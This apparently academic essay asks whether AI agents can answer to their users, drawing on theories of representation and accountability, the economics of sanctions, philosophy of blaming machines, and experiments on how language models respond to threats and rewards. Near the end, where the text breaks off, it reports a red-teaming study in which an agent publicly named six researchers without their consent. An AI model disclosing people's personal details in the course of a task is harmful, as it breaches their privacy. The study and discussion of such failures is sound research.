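# Sanction, Removal and Reason-Giving: Can an AI Agent Answer to Its User?

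## What it means for a representative to answer to the represented

A representative acts on behalf of someone else, as a member of parliament does for voters, a lawyer for a client, or a broker for an investor. Political theorists disagree about what makes someone a representative. On the accountability view, it is that they must later answer to the represented for what they did. AI agents are systems that use an AI model to take actions for a user, such as buying things, writing to other people or changing files. They now do work that people used to hand to human representatives. Whether they can answer to their users as the accountability view requires depends partly on facts about the software and partly on what "answering" involves, which theorists define in different ways.

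Suppose a user tells an AI agent to book only refundable flights, and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $640. The user can ask why it did that, correct it, threaten it, or switch to another agent. These would all be ordinary ways of holding a human travel agent to account, but it is unclear whether any of them holds an AI agent to account.

### Before the act and after it

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin gave the accountability view its best-known formulation in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), a study of the many ways people use the word, though she did not hold the view herself. According to the political theorist Yamaoka in *政治におけるアカウンタビリティ* (2006), an article on accountability in politics, she found it scattered through other people's writings and nowhere worked out as a theory. In Yamaoka's paraphrase of her definition, a representative is someone who must answer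 to another for what he does, and who must ultimately answer to the people he represents.

The definition settles both who is a representative and whom they represent, and the word "ultimately" can affect the answer. If an AI agent reports to its user every evening, but the developer (the company that trains the model and can change it) has the final say over its conduct, then on Pitkin's wording the agent looks more like the developer's representative than the user's.

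Pitkin contrasted this view with another, on which prior authorization makes the representative. Her main example was Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), in which people create a sovereign by authorizing him in advance to act in their name. From then on his acts bind them, and he owes them nothing in return. Yamaoka remarks that if representation were only this, it would leave no room for accountability. A follower of the authorization view would ask whether the user's permission to buy flights covered the $640 ticket, given the instruction about refunds. A follower of the accountability view can leave that question open, because they care about whether the agent has to answer to the user now that it has bought the ticket.

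Pitkin called both views "formalistic" because they define representation by how it begins or ends, with the appointment or the reckoning, and pass over what happens in between. *Political Representation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarises her as saying that neither view supplies a standard for how well a representative behaves. An observer can check only whether the representative gained the position legitimately, or whether constituents can punish her and she has responded to them. Pitkin's main objection is that the formalistic theorist allowed "no limits on, or standards for, the conduct of a representative". People who favour the accountability view usually want it to make representatives attend to the needs and claims of the represented, but a duty to answer later does not specify how to act now. Pitkin concedes that the prospect of facing re-election may constrain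 a politician, but it guarantees no particular behaviour.

The objection has an odd consequence in the flight case. An agent that always buys the right ticket but answers to nobody would not count as the user's representative, while one that buys the wrong ticket and afterwards answers for it would.

Defenders of the accountability view can reply that people who expect to answer for their conduct later behave differently beforehand. James Madison argued in *The Federalist* that members of the House of Representatives would foresee the day when their power ends and voters review how they used it, a passage that the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2014) uses in *Accountability*. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, quotes Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, as saying that many actors outside elections also anticipate bad verdicts and adjust their policies in advance. This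 is a good reply for politicians, but it depends on facts about them that the definition does not mention, namely that they remember an election is coming and want to keep their seats. Pitkin's objection would still apply in full to an actor that did not foresee the review, or to which the review made no difference. Only evidence about AI agents can settle whether they are actors of that sort.

Pitkin still kept some accountability in the theory she finally defended. She concluded that representing people means furthering their interests in a way that responds to their wishes, and that a representative whose judgment conflicts with those wishes owes them reasons.

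### An account owed to someone

Waldron draws on the law of agency, in which a principal empowers an agent to act for her because she lacks the skill or the time. (His agents are human beings; this report always calls the software an "AI agent".) He uses the term agent-accountability for the duty the agent owes the principal. She may demand an account of what he has been doing in her name and, once she has it, may sanction him, replace him or end the relationship. Waldron's example is his realtor, who arranges the purchase of a house and may even hold a power of attorney. The client can insist on a full account and dismiss the realtor if he thinks badly of it.

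Waldron contrasts this with what he calls forensic accountability, where a tribunal assesses someone's actions under an established norm, as when a court tries a deposed tyrant. Waldron says the defendant is not really accountable to anybody, only to the law, whereas the realtor is accountable to his client. A principal also decides for herself on what basis to judge, rather than applying a norm laid down beforehand.

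Suppose the AI agent had instead bought a refundable ticket, but for a flight at five in the morning with two changes. It would have broken no instruction, and a tribunal that judged it only by the user's instructions would have to acquit it. The user could still demand an explanation and think the choice a poor one. Waldron argues more generally that if principals could judge agents only by the instructions they had given, the relation would become more like forensic accountability, and that an agent with no explicit instructions is still accountable.

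This partly concedes Pitkin's objection, since the standard may not exist until the principal passes judgment. The concession matters less for a user and an AI agent than it does in politics, because one user can state a standard in advance more easily than millions of voters can tell a legislator what they will hold against her. If the user says "refundable only", the agent has a standard to act on when it makes a purchase. The difficulty remains where the instructions don't cover a case and the agent has to guess how the user will later judge its choice.

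On Waldron's view, the agent owes the principal an account even when nothing has gone wrong and nobody is thinking of dismissing him. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees. The agent must also tell the principal what he has done rather than leave her to find out, and if at all possible he must do so in a form she can understand, as a lawyer does when explaining a plea bargain to a client. Waldron counts this as part of being accountable, not merely a means to it. By this measure, an AI agent that leaves only a log of several hundred clicks and page loads has not yet given its user an account, even if the refund terms appear somewhere in the log.

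Waldron also explains why he prefers agency to the related legal idea of a trust. A trust has three roles: the settlor sets it up, the trustee manages it, and the beneficiary gains from it. The beneficiary is mostly passive. She can benefit greatly without the trustee ever having to answer to her directly, and to call the trustee to account she has to go through a court, under rigid conditions and on the settlor's terms. Waldron thinks this is a bad model for democracy, but it may fit some AI products uncomfortably well. A developer that trains a model to serve users well, on terms the developer wrote, is somewhat like a settlor, and the user is somewhat like a beneficiary.

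### From account to judgment

Researchers who study accountability in government have broken the process down into steps. For Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, "forum" being the general word for whoever receives the account. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Thomas Schillemans, whose work the computer scientists Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, draw on, describes three phases:

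- In the information phase, the actor reports on its conduct and performance.
- In the debating phase, the forum weighs the report and may ask for more, while the actor answers questions and defends what it did.
- In the judgment phase, the forum reaches a conclusion and decides whether to sanction the actor, and how.

Schillemans also identifies a minimal consensus among scholars who otherwise define accountability differently. They agree that it means answerability to those with a legitimate claim on the work, that it applies to agents who perform tasks for others, that it is retrospective, and that it concerns behaviour and results. Given this last point, an AI agent isn't accountable just because it copies its user's tastes so closely that it nearly always picks what the user would have picked, since that resemblance concerns what the agent is like rather than what it did.

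Kun finds these phases in the Magna Carta of 1215, under which the English barons were to elect twenty-five of their number to watch over the king's promises. If the king or his officials broke one, four of the twenty-five would go to him, declare the offence and demand immediate redress, backed by the barons' armed force. Kun concludes that too much of today's AI is unaccountable because people cannot question it, discuss its actions with it, or sanction it.

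That seems right for a bank's loan-scoring system, but it fits a conversational AI agent less well. The user with the $640 ticket can question the agent, get a fluent reply within seconds, and dispute that reply for as long as they like, so the information and debating phases both appear to take place. It is uncertain, though, whether the reply tells the user why the agent bought the ticket or only seems to, and whether the user's verdict has any consequence for the agent. Kun's own proposal does not help much here, because it has the forum question a responsible party, such as the developer, *about* the AI, so the AI itself need not answer.

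The political theorist Jane Mansbridge separates two senses of accountability that the three phases do not distinguish. Representatives can be accountable in that they explain what they have done and why, or in that those they represent can sanction them for wrongdoing, for instance by voting them out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she worries that writers on representation rely too heavily on sanctions, which often do not work. She gives more weight to explanation, whether as a one-way narrative or a two-way exchange, especially where the principal has chosen an agent who already wants the same things. A user might get an honest and complete explanation from an AI agent that no sanction affects, or might have an effective way to penalize an agent whose explanations are worthless. Each way of answering therefore needs to be examined separately before looking for a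 single yes or no.

In 2005, Bovens defined accountability as a relationship in which the actor *feels* an obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct. In his 2007 definition, the actor *has* one. The difference is slight for human officials, since most of those who have such an obligation feel it to some degree. It could be decisive for an AI agent, because nobody knows how to show that an AI agent feels obliged to do anything. For the agent to have an obligation, it might be enough that the user is entitled to an account and the agent reliably supplies it, although some philosophers will object that nothing can have a duty unless it can grasp that it has one.

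Cranefield and Oren observe that work on accountability in computing usually treats AI systems as objects of accountability, whose behaviour people must track and constrain. They ask instead what a software agent would need in order to take part in the process itself. Part of their answer is that, before anyone asks for an account, the agent has to decide what information to preserve and choose its actions knowing that someone may later question them. Even if an AI agent seemed willing to answer, it would have little to offer in the information phase if it had kept no record of the fares it compared.

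### The parts of an AI agent

The same person, Waldron's realtor, signs the papers, remembers signing them, explains himself and loses the commission. An AI agent, by contrast, is made up of parts that different people control.

At the centre of the agent is a model. Its developer trains it, which fixes a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to its input. Users of a commercial product cannot ordinarily change the weights, and the same weights commonly serve many users. Other software assembles the model's input. This input includes standing instructions, which the model receives every time it runs. The company that offers the product writes some of these, and the user may add others, such as the rule about refundable flights. The input also includes memory, which consists of notes the software has saved from earlier sessions. Without these notes,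 the model starts each session with no trace of the last. The model acts by writing requests to tools, which are programs such as a fare search, a calendar or an airline's payment page. Permissions limit those requests, for example by setting which accounts the agent may use, how much it may spend, and whether the user must approve a purchase first.

In the flight case, the model receives the user's rule along with the task, requests a search, gets back a list of fares and requests a purchase. The permissions allow the $640 purchase, and the airline charges the card. The mistake may have arisen because the software dropped the rule from an overlong input or the search tool mislabelled the fare. Or the model may have received both the rule and the correct fare information and, given its weights, picked the cheaper ticket anyway.

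The user can question, correct or threaten the agent, or switch to another, and these options affect different parts of this assembly. When the user asks a question, the same weights generate new text, with or without a record of the purchase. A correction usually changes an instruction or a memory note, while the developer decides whether to change the weights. A threat only adds to the model's input. Switching may replace the whole assembly or only the model inside it.

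The user could also complain to the company and get the $640 back. Cranefield and Oren list redress and compensation among the remedies an accountability process can produce. Many users will care most about the money, but the company, rather than the agent, would have answered to them.

After an AI agent has acted on the user's behalf, can the user make the agent itself answer, either by giving the user a true account of what it did and why or by bearing consequences that depend on the user's judgment? If asking, correcting, threatening and switching all fail to do this, the agent is not the user's representative on the accountability view. It might still be one on a view that requires only prior authorization, or only that the agent further the user's interests.

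An AI agent's usefulness to its user also would not count as evidence that it answers to that user. Waldron describes a kind of monarchy in which the realm belongs to the king, who has promised to look after his people. His sheriff may take great care of their welfare, and may have to explain himself if he neglects it, but he explains himself to the king rather than to the people.

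## What a sanction requires of the one who is sanctioned

A sanction is a burden that someone imposes on an agent for doing something, or threatens to impose if the agent does it. Whether something is a burden depends on who bears it. A $50 fine is a burden to most people, but not to someone who has no use for money. If the user with the $640 ticket threatens to punish the AI agent for its next mistake, the threat can influence the agent only if the punishment would matter to it in some way. Philosophers disagree about what "mattering" has to involve, and political theorists disagree about how much of accountability is lost if nothing the user does matters to the agent.

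### The deterrence condition

Suppose an agent can gain something from a lapse, meaning any departure from what the principal wants. A human travel agent might save half an hour by not checking the refund terms. Call this gain g. The principal catches the lapse and sanctions it with probability p, and the agent attaches a loss V to the sanction. Both g and V are values to the agent, in the same units. By lapsing, the agent expects to come out ahead by g − p × V, and by behaving well it gains and loses nothing. The threat therefore deters the lapse when

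p × V ≥ g.

Suppose an agent gains g = 10 by lapsing and has a probability p = 0.4 of losing V as a result. If V is 30, the expected loss is 12, which exceeds the gain, so the threat deters. If V is 20, the expected loss is 8, so the agent expects to be 2 better off by lapsing. The break-even value of V is g/p, or 25. If V is 0, the expected loss is 0 and the threat never deters.

The sanction fails in both of the last two cases, but the principal can fix this only when V is 20. She can then watch the agent more closely, since catching half of all lapses would be enough. When V is 0, she could catch every lapse and make the punishment ten times larger without affecting the agent's choice. Promising a reward would not help either, because the threat of withholding a bonus gives the agent no reason to choose differently if it places no value on the bonus.

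The condition also assumes that the principal never sanctions good conduct. Users sometimes will, for instance when an airline changes its refund terms after the sale and the user blames the agent. If a well-behaved agent faces a sanction with probability q, deterrence depends on the difference between p and q, and the condition becomes (p − q) × V ≥ g. With V at 30 and q at 0.1, the left side falls from 12 to 9, and a threat that was sufficient before no longer is. If a user sanctions good and bad conduct equally often, the sanctions deter nothing, however much the agent dislikes them.

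For an AI agent, the gain g from a lapse can stand for whatever weighs in favour of the lapse when the agent chooses. Training might have left the agent inclined, for example, to finish tasks quickly or to prefer the lower price.

The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham's first rule for setting punishments, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), was that a punishment must be large enough to outweigh the profit of the offence. Political scientists later applied the same reasoning to elections. *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) models voters who cannot see how hard a politician works. They see only results, which depend on both effort and conditions outside the politician's control. In each term, the incumbent learns how favourable conditions are and then decides how much effort to make. The voters re-elect him if the result,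 effort multiplied by conditions, reaches a target.

Effort beyond what the target requires earns the incumbent nothing, so he does either just enough to reach it or nothing at all. The effort needed is the target divided by the conditions. He makes that effort only if the burden of it is no greater than what he would lose by leaving office. This is the deterrence condition again, with the burden of effort as g and the loss of office as V, and p is 1 because an incumbent who does nothing is sure to lose office.

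Suppose that effort and the value of office are measured on the same scale, that keeping office is worth 0.8 to the incumbent, and that the voters' target is 0.4. Conditions range from 0 to 1. If they are at 0.8, he needs an effort of 0.5 and makes it. If they are at 0.4, he needs an effort of 1, which is more than office is worth to him, so he makes no effort and accepts defeat. Now suppose office is worth only 0.3. Even perfect conditions would require an effort of 0.4, so he never tries, and the voters can get him to make an effort only by lowering the target. If office is worth nothing to him, he makes no effort to meet any target above zero.

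Ferejohn likewise concluded that voters can expect almost nothing from whoever holds a very unattractive office. He also found that a party likely to return to power soon after a defeat is harder to control, because it has less to lose. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control: a comment*, corrected part of his analysis, in which voters set the same target every term. Voters do better by starting with a strict target and relaxing it over time, because the prospect of easier terms later makes office worth more now. In one case that the comment solves, the incumbent's chance of re-election is one half in the first term and rises towards about 0.68. The correction does not change the incumbent's own calculation. If anything, it makes V more important, since the promise of easier terms later motivates only an incumbent who wants those terms.

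Ferejohn assumes that politicians want to keep their jobs, which is reasonable. Cranefield and Oren similarly assume that a rational software agent will probably put more resources into goals for which it is accountable, so as to avoid sanctions. Both assumptions make V positive. For an AI agent built on a language model, we need evidence that V is positive, and we should look for it in experiments on how models respond to threats.

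### Whether accountability needs sanctions at all

If V turns out to be zero, the user may have lost accountability altogether or only one of its tools, depending on how accountability is defined. Theorists disagree about that definition.

In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, James Fearon (1999) makes sanctions part of the definition of accountability. On his definition, A is accountable to B if there is an understanding that A must act in some way on B's behalf, and if formal or informal rules give B the power to sanction or reward A for what A does in that role. Employees, chief executives and heads of university departments all meet both conditions. An AI agent would not meet the second if the user could neither sanction nor reward it, however fully it reported. Fearon objects that talk of accountability without sanctions "blurs accountability with moral responsibility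 and does not square with ordinary usage".

Fearon's wording leaves open whether it counts as a sanction when the rules let B do something to A that A does not mind. For example, a product might let users take "points" away from an AI agent that makes no use of them. Fearon would probably deny that this is a sanction, because he is interested in how far incentives lead an agent to do what the principal would want, and these points give the agent no incentive.

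Waldron quotes Fearon's objection but rejects it. The duty to account that Waldron describes does not depend on a sanction, because the agent spends the principal's money and takes on obligations that she may have to meet. She may therefore ask what he is doing for any reason. Waldron says he agrees on this point with the political theorist Mark Philp. He thinks Robert Behn, a scholar of public management, would dumb the idea down. Behn complains that dictionaries define accountability as explaining and justifying, when people who want to hold someone accountable are usually planning a punishment.

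Philp (2009), in *Delimiting Democratic Accountability*, complains more broadly that people often distort the concept of accountability when they use it in theoretical models. Ferejohn's model may be an example if one takes it to describe all of accountability. Its voters look at the result and then keep or remove the incumbent, who never has to answer questions or explain himself.

The political scientist Staffan Lindberg takes a position between Fearon's and Waldron's. In Lindberg (2009), *Accountability: the core concept and its subtypes*, accountability requires someone who gives the account, someone who receives it, and an area of decisions that it covers. The receiver must have the right to demand information and justification and to sanction the other party for failing to supply them, but need not have the power to punish the decisions themselves. Lindberg's example is the ombudsman,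 who can make officials disclose and justify what they did, and can go to court if they refuse, but typically cannot punish them for the decision. He still requires a sanction for withholding information or justification because without it officials would disclose only what they felt comfortable disclosing, and would in effect be holding themselves to account.

Lindberg also excludes "puppets", actors who merely extend someone else's will, because accountability applies only to those with some discretion. An AI agent that picks one of forty fares has some discretion, even though its developer shaped how it picks.

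Waldron seems right that the duty to report doesn't depend on a threat, and Lindberg seems right that a duty nobody can enforce does little for the person it is owed to. But a threat is only one means of enforcement. The software around the model can record every search and purchase without the model's cooperation, so the user gets the information part of the account even if V is zero. She doesn't get the justification, because a list of purchases contains no reasons. For those, she has to rely on how the developer has trained the model. A V of zero would therefore rule out accountability as Fearon defines it and weaken it as Lindberg defines it. Under Waldron's definition, the agent could still owe an account and give one.

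### Three meanings of caring about a sanction

Suppose the user warns the AI agent that she will withdraw its permission to make purchases if it buys one more wrong ticket. If she says the agent cares about this, she might mean any of three different things.

She might mean that the agent would feel the loss as bad, as a person feels humiliation or boredom. This requires conscious experience. Or she might mean that the loss would frustrate one of the agent's goals, such as completing bookings, whether or not it feels anything. Or she might mean only that the agent would act differently afterwards, for example because the software saved a note about her complaint and gives it to the model before the next booking.

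Deterrence requires the agent to have a goal that the sanction would frustrate. Feeling is not enough, because an agent could suffer from a sanction and still disregard the prospect of suffering when it chooses. Feeling is also unnecessary, because V is positive if the goal of completing bookings is strong enough in the agent's choices, even if the agent has no experiences. Being changed afterwards is not enough either, since the deterrence condition concerns a choice made before the sanction arrives. A note reading "refundable only" may prevent the next bad purchase, but the prospect of getting such a note did not prevent the $640 one. An agent that wanted to stay as it was might be deterred by the prospect of a change, but then it would have a goal that the change would frustrate.

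The agent also has to take the threat into account when it chooses. A human employee remembers yesterday's warning, but a model can respond to an earlier warning only if the software includes it in the current input.

Theories of punishment require different things of the person punished because they give punishment different aims. The philosopher Zac Cogley discusses several of these aims in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient. They fall roughly under the three meanings of caring, as follows.

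| Aim of punishment | What the one punished must be like |
|---|---|
| Giving wrongdoers what they deserve | Open to harm: on some views it must feel the punishment as bad, on others a frustrated goal may do |
| Deterring the wrongdoer | Has a goal that the punishment would frustrate, and foresees it |
| Deterring others | Nothing in particular; the others need goals and foresight |
| Reforming the wrongdoer | Changes in the right direction as a result |
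| Condemning the act | Nothing, if the message is for onlookers; able to recognise blame, if the message is for the wrongdoer |

Most of these aims are not defined in terms of suffering. An argument that machines cannot be punished because they cannot suffer therefore applies at most to desert, unless it includes a premise that another aim also depends on suffering.

### Punishing something that cannot suffer

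The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow's "Killer Robots" (2007). Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly indicated that they want to surrender. A human pilot would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks who should face trial here and finds no good answer. The programmers may have warned everyone that the system could choose the wrong targets. The commander's orders did not determine what the machine did. He also argues that the machine cannot be punished.

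As Cogley reports the argument, Sparrow allows that an advanced machine could have desires, and that people could frustrate them by confining or destroying it. He denies that this would be punishment, because frustrating a desire is not the same as causing suffering. The suffering must also compel us morally, so that if we learned the machine was innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. Sparrow adds that building machines that can suffer in this way would create a dilemma, because armies want robots to keep soldiers out of danger, and they would then have to keep the robots out of danger too.

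One may doubt Sparrow's claim that frustrating a machine's desires would not punish it. Courts punish people by taking away money or liberty, and they do not check that the convict suffers. A prisoner who likes the routine of prison has still served his sentence. Sparrow could answer that his test is whether punishing by mistake would be a terrible wrong. Imprisoning such a man by mistake would still meet that test, but few people believe that switching off an aircraft would. The test may therefore concern moral standing, for which suffering is only the usual evidence.

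Cogley instead replies by supposing that future military robots will feel no pain, but that engineers will give them what he calls machine guilt. This internal state represents an action as wrong, represents how serious the wrong was, and causes the robot to revise how it ranks its options. He concedes that treatment which harms nobody may not strictly be punishment, so he uses "punishment*" for measures such as disabling the robot in a way that expresses condemnation. He then asks why it matters that punishment hurts. One reason is that the pain of guilt helps humans reform, but he thinks it would be an improvement if a robot could reform without pain. Another is that people enjoy hurting those who have hurt others, but he thinks a practice is no worse for failing to satisfy this desire.

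The reply is persuasive about reform. But near the end Cogley asks why engineers shouldn't build the robot to revise its ranking as soon as someone tells it that it did wrong. He accepts that they could, and says the choice depends on how closely people want to copy their existing practice of punishment. His question weakens the case for calling any of this a sanction, because if telling the robot is enough, disabling it does nothing more to improve it. That leaves only correction, a change that makes the agent act better next time, whether or not the change is bad for the agent.

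Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Cogley also discusses, think that punishment does not suit machines. They treat autonomous weapons as engineered products and accept their use if the weapons endanger non-combatants less than an all-human army would and the risk is as low as technology allows. Nobody is to blame when a bridge correctly built for the worst storm in 500 years falls in a worse one. Cogley objects that we would not reason this way about a well-trained soldier who commits a war crime, and that a machine able to make moral distinctions is more like the soldier. An agent that books flights seems more like the bridge. Few users will think that justice demands suffering over a $640 ticket, and many would be content with a refund and a lower error rate.

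Sparrow's argument leaves mostly open whether an AI agent can answer to its user. Even if he is right that desert requires suffering, the accountability view relies on the prospect of being judged to shape conduct beforehand, as Madison thought it would in the House of Representatives. For that, the agent must have a goal, and Sparrow grants that a machine could have desires that its punishers might frustrate.

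### What blame can do without harming anyone

Scolding is the mildest and most common sanction available to a user. The fullest study of whether it makes sense to blame a machine is *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, by the philosophers Altehenger and Menges (2024). They ask what blame does for people and whether it could do the same when the target is an AI system. They consider only systems that are agents in a minimal sense, with states that represent the world, states that motivate, and a capacity to act on both. They assume that many existing systems already qualify. They conclude that there is some reason to blame such systems, but that other reasons may outweigh it.

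Retribution is the one function of blame that fails when the target is a machine. Altehenger and Menges do not think it valuable anyway, since they see harming the guilty as no good in itself. They also doubt that blame could harm a machine. To harm something, one must cause it bad experiences, frustrate its desires, set back its interests or lower its quality of life. Present systems plausibly have no conscious experience, and it is unclear what it would mean for them to have interests or a quality of life. Altehenger and Menges are sympathetic to the idea that AI systems have desires, but see no reason to think that blame generally frustrates them. Most humans want not to be blamed, but assuming the same of a machine would treat it as human without grounds. They admit that this reasoning is sketchy and claim only that it is more plausible than the alternative for systems of the near future.

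In terms of the deterrence condition, they are saying that V is probably zero for blame alone. V could still be positive for a sanction aimed at a goal the system does have.

Changing behaviour is more promising. It requires the system to recognise blame and process it as feedback. A human supervisor could read users' complaints and alter the system's priorities, or the system could learn from a large collection of blaming responses. Altehenger and Menges see no obstacle to this in principle, and think machines would even have some advantages over people. A well-programmed machine would not blame the user back or look for someone else to accuse. They also think it would not suffer from weakness of will, so it would act on what it had learned. That last claim depends on training being very reliable.

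Blame also starts conversations in which a wrongdoer can explain, justify or apologise. Altehenger and Menges thought current systems, including ChatGPT, could not do this because they could not explain how they reached their decisions. But people can learn from discussing a wrong even when the wrongdoer cannot take part, as they do when they discuss the wrongs of long-dead slaveholders. They can talk in the same way about a self-driving car that puts its passengers' speed above the safety of pedestrians.

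Pedestrians who protest likewise put it on record that their safety counts, and this makes sense whether or not the car understands. Blame can also show bystanders which standards the speaker holds and reassure a victim that someone is on her side. Altehenger and Menges imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first, and suppose that many diners would feel the need to object aloud.

The last function of blame is managing relationships. Altehenger and Menges follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in describing blame as recognizing that someone has fallen short of what a relationship requires and then adjusting one's attitudes. For example, an employer whose butler grows careless with the staff plan gives the job to someone else. Users could likewise stop relying on an AI system that draws up the staff plan and order another if it began to neglect the plan to hunt for bargains online.

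If blame does no harm, it is also easier to justify. Blaming a person who isn't blameworthy is unfair largely because blame hurts, and Altehenger and Menges argue that this objection doesn't apply to machines. They take more seriously the worry that blaming the machine lets its designer or company escape blame. They accept that this can outweigh the reason for blaming the system, but reply that in some cases no human is to blame, and in others a victim needs support immediately while the real culprit is out of reach.

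These functions differ in how much they help a user who wants her AI agent to answer to her. Protest and signalling would succeed just as well against a dead slaveholder, so their success cannot show that the agent answers to anyone. Conversation that people have only among themselves has the same weakness. It would count only if the agent took part and told the truth about its reasons. Managing the relationship amounts to no longer using the agent, which is removal, and changing its behaviour is correction. Altehenger and Menges do not claim otherwise, since they asked whether blaming AI has a point. But none of the functions they think blame can serve involves making the agent worse off.

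### Whether it is enough that people feel satisfied

People may want retribution against machines whether or not it makes sense. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that this could open a "retribution gap". According to Cogley, Danaher holds that people are born wanting wrongdoers to get what they deserve, and predicts that robots will not seem to deserve anything. When a robot does serious harm, people will therefore want to punish but have no target. Danaher fears that they will look for scapegoats among programmers and manufacturers. He also notes that many unpunished harms might weaken belief in retribution, which Cogley thinks might not be bad.

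The gap exists only if people find machines unsuitable to punish, and some evidence suggests that they don't. In an experiment by Kahn and colleagues that Cogley describes, participants had to find seven objects in a game judged by a robot called Robovie. Everyone found more than seven, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Experimenters were secretly controlling the robot, though 71% of participants believed that it was acting on its own. Afterwards, 65% held Robovie accountable to some degree. Nobody held a vending machine accountable at all, and most held a human fully accountable. But these people lost a game because of the error, and holding a robot accountable for that isn't the same as wanting to punish it.

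In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) found little research on the desire to punish AI. The most direct evidence they report comes from Lima and colleagues, whose participants held AI moderately responsible for harm and said they wanted to punish it, even though they were mostly unwilling to grant it the assets or independence that Lima and colleagues consider preconditions for punishment. Participants also expected punishment to fail as retribution and as a deterrent against repeating the mistake, and thought it could serve only to reform the system, which is close to the philosophers' own verdict.

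In an earlier experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, people played a game in which a computer program divided a sum of money unfairly. When participants discovered this, they gave up some of their own reward so that the computer would receive less, though they later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer. In the terms of the deterrence condition, they had paid for a sanction with p at 1 and V at 0. Ungless and colleagues suggest that such studies may show a conflict between considered judgment and impulse.

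Blaming the developer instead of the AI may not satisfy people. Ungless and colleagues cite the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that victims cannot simply choose to be satisfied by punishing someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering. Punishing the AI might not satisfy them either. People may not think that deleting a program harms it, and it is unclear which copy or version of a widely used system is the culprit. Ungless and colleagues therefore warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which victims feel that nobody has answered for what happened, however the law responds. They add that ignoring such expectations could damage the law's standing with the public.

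Those are good reasons to take the desire seriously, but satisfying it cannot be what makes an agent accountable. Suppose a developer adds a button for reporting bad conduct that makes the AI agent display a contrite message, go offline for an hour, and then carry on exactly as before. The user who presses it might be fully satisfied, but she would still have no explanation of why the agent bought the ticket, and the prospect of her pressing the button would not affect its next choice. The button might even leave her worse off, because she would be less likely to complain to the company. Joanna Bryson and colleagues, whose work Ungless and colleagues also review, raise a related legal concern that companies could assign responsibility to an AI whose punishment serves no purpose.

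The same holds for a human politician who has lost interest in the job. Voters may enjoy throwing him out, but in Ferejohn's model they have not controlled him, because he had no reason to work for their approval while he held office. He may still have explained himself to them, which Waldron would count as accountability and Fearon would not. Whether a user's displeasure gives an AI agent any more reason than this politician had depends on what goals, if any, present models act on when someone threatens them.

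## How AI agents respond to threats, rewards and blame

One way to find out whether a sanction matters to an AI model is to threaten the model and see what it does. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) did this with five models in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They also offered the models money, tried to make them feel guilty, and told them their work was pointless.

### Threats and promises in the prompt

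Nahum and colleagues collected 1,305 small tasks, such as explaining a piece of code or counting to a billion, and asked each model how motivated it was to do them, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then put one of ten short framings in front of each task and asked again. Some framings promised $1,000 for success or threatened a punishment or a loss of money. Others appealed to guilt, competition or a sense of purpose. Two presented the task as meaningless or futile. The threats, rewards and appeals all raised the models' reported motivation, and the two discouraging framings lowered it by more.

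The models' ratings of their own motivation are not arbitrary, since the models gave similar ratings when asked twice and, in separate sessions, tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. But because the models learned from human writing, they may be giving the ratings a person would give. For instance, they rated themselves highly motivated to volunteer at an animal shelter, which none of them could do.

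A choice between tasks is better evidence than a rating. Nahum and colleagues gave each model 1,500 pairs of tasks and told it to pick one and do it, but stopped it once it had picked. One randomly chosen task in each pair came with a promise of money, a threat of punishment or a claim that effort was futile. If the framing made no difference, a model would pick the framed task about half the time. The table shows how often each model picked it.

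| Model | $1,000 reward | Punishment | Futility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 43.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 83.7% | 75.6% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0% | 78.6% | 0.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.1% | 50.4% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.9% | 62.5% | 2.4% |
| Average | 81.1% | 62.1% | 12.5% |

Every model favoured the task with the reward and avoided the futile one. The threat had a less consistent effect. Three models shifted towards the threatened task, Mistral hardly reacted, and GPT-4o shifted away from it. Either response could make sense for a person, who might take on the task to avoid being punished for neglecting it, or avoid it for fear of being punished for failing. But a user cannot tell from these results whether adding a threat to a request will make her agent more or less likely to do the task.

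The user with the $640 ticket has a different problem, because her agent accepted the task and she wants it to work more carefully. Nahum and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the models' work, and found that threats and rewards improved it for some models and not for others. The threat of losing money had more effect than the promise of gaining it in every model except Llama, much as people tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. Only the discouraging framings had the same effect on all five models, which put in less effort and did worse work. The models may simply have been following instructions. The futility framing told them that "there is no point in trying hard", which they could have taken as permission to do less.

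If the models weighed sanctions as the deterrence condition describes, a large or likely punishment should influence them more than a small or unlikely one. Nahum and colleagues used a single wording for each framing, so their results can't show whether the models weighed the loss or reacted to the tone of the sentence. They claim only that the models behave as if they were motivated. The five models are also much less capable than those that run AI agents today, and a more capable model might not treat the $1,000 as real.

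### Blame from someone other than the user

Blame had much larger effects in a less controlled experiment. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to make a group of AI agents misbehave. The agents had their own email accounts, files that stored their memories and instructions, and access to the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner, in effect its user, who set it up and could change its permissions.

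Ash, an agent running on Kimi K2.5 and owned by Chris, published a post about its first week of sending emails that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained in a public channel that this violated their privacy. Ash apologised and offered to remove Alex's name or the whole list. Alex dismissed this offer and each later concession, and kept asking for a larger one.

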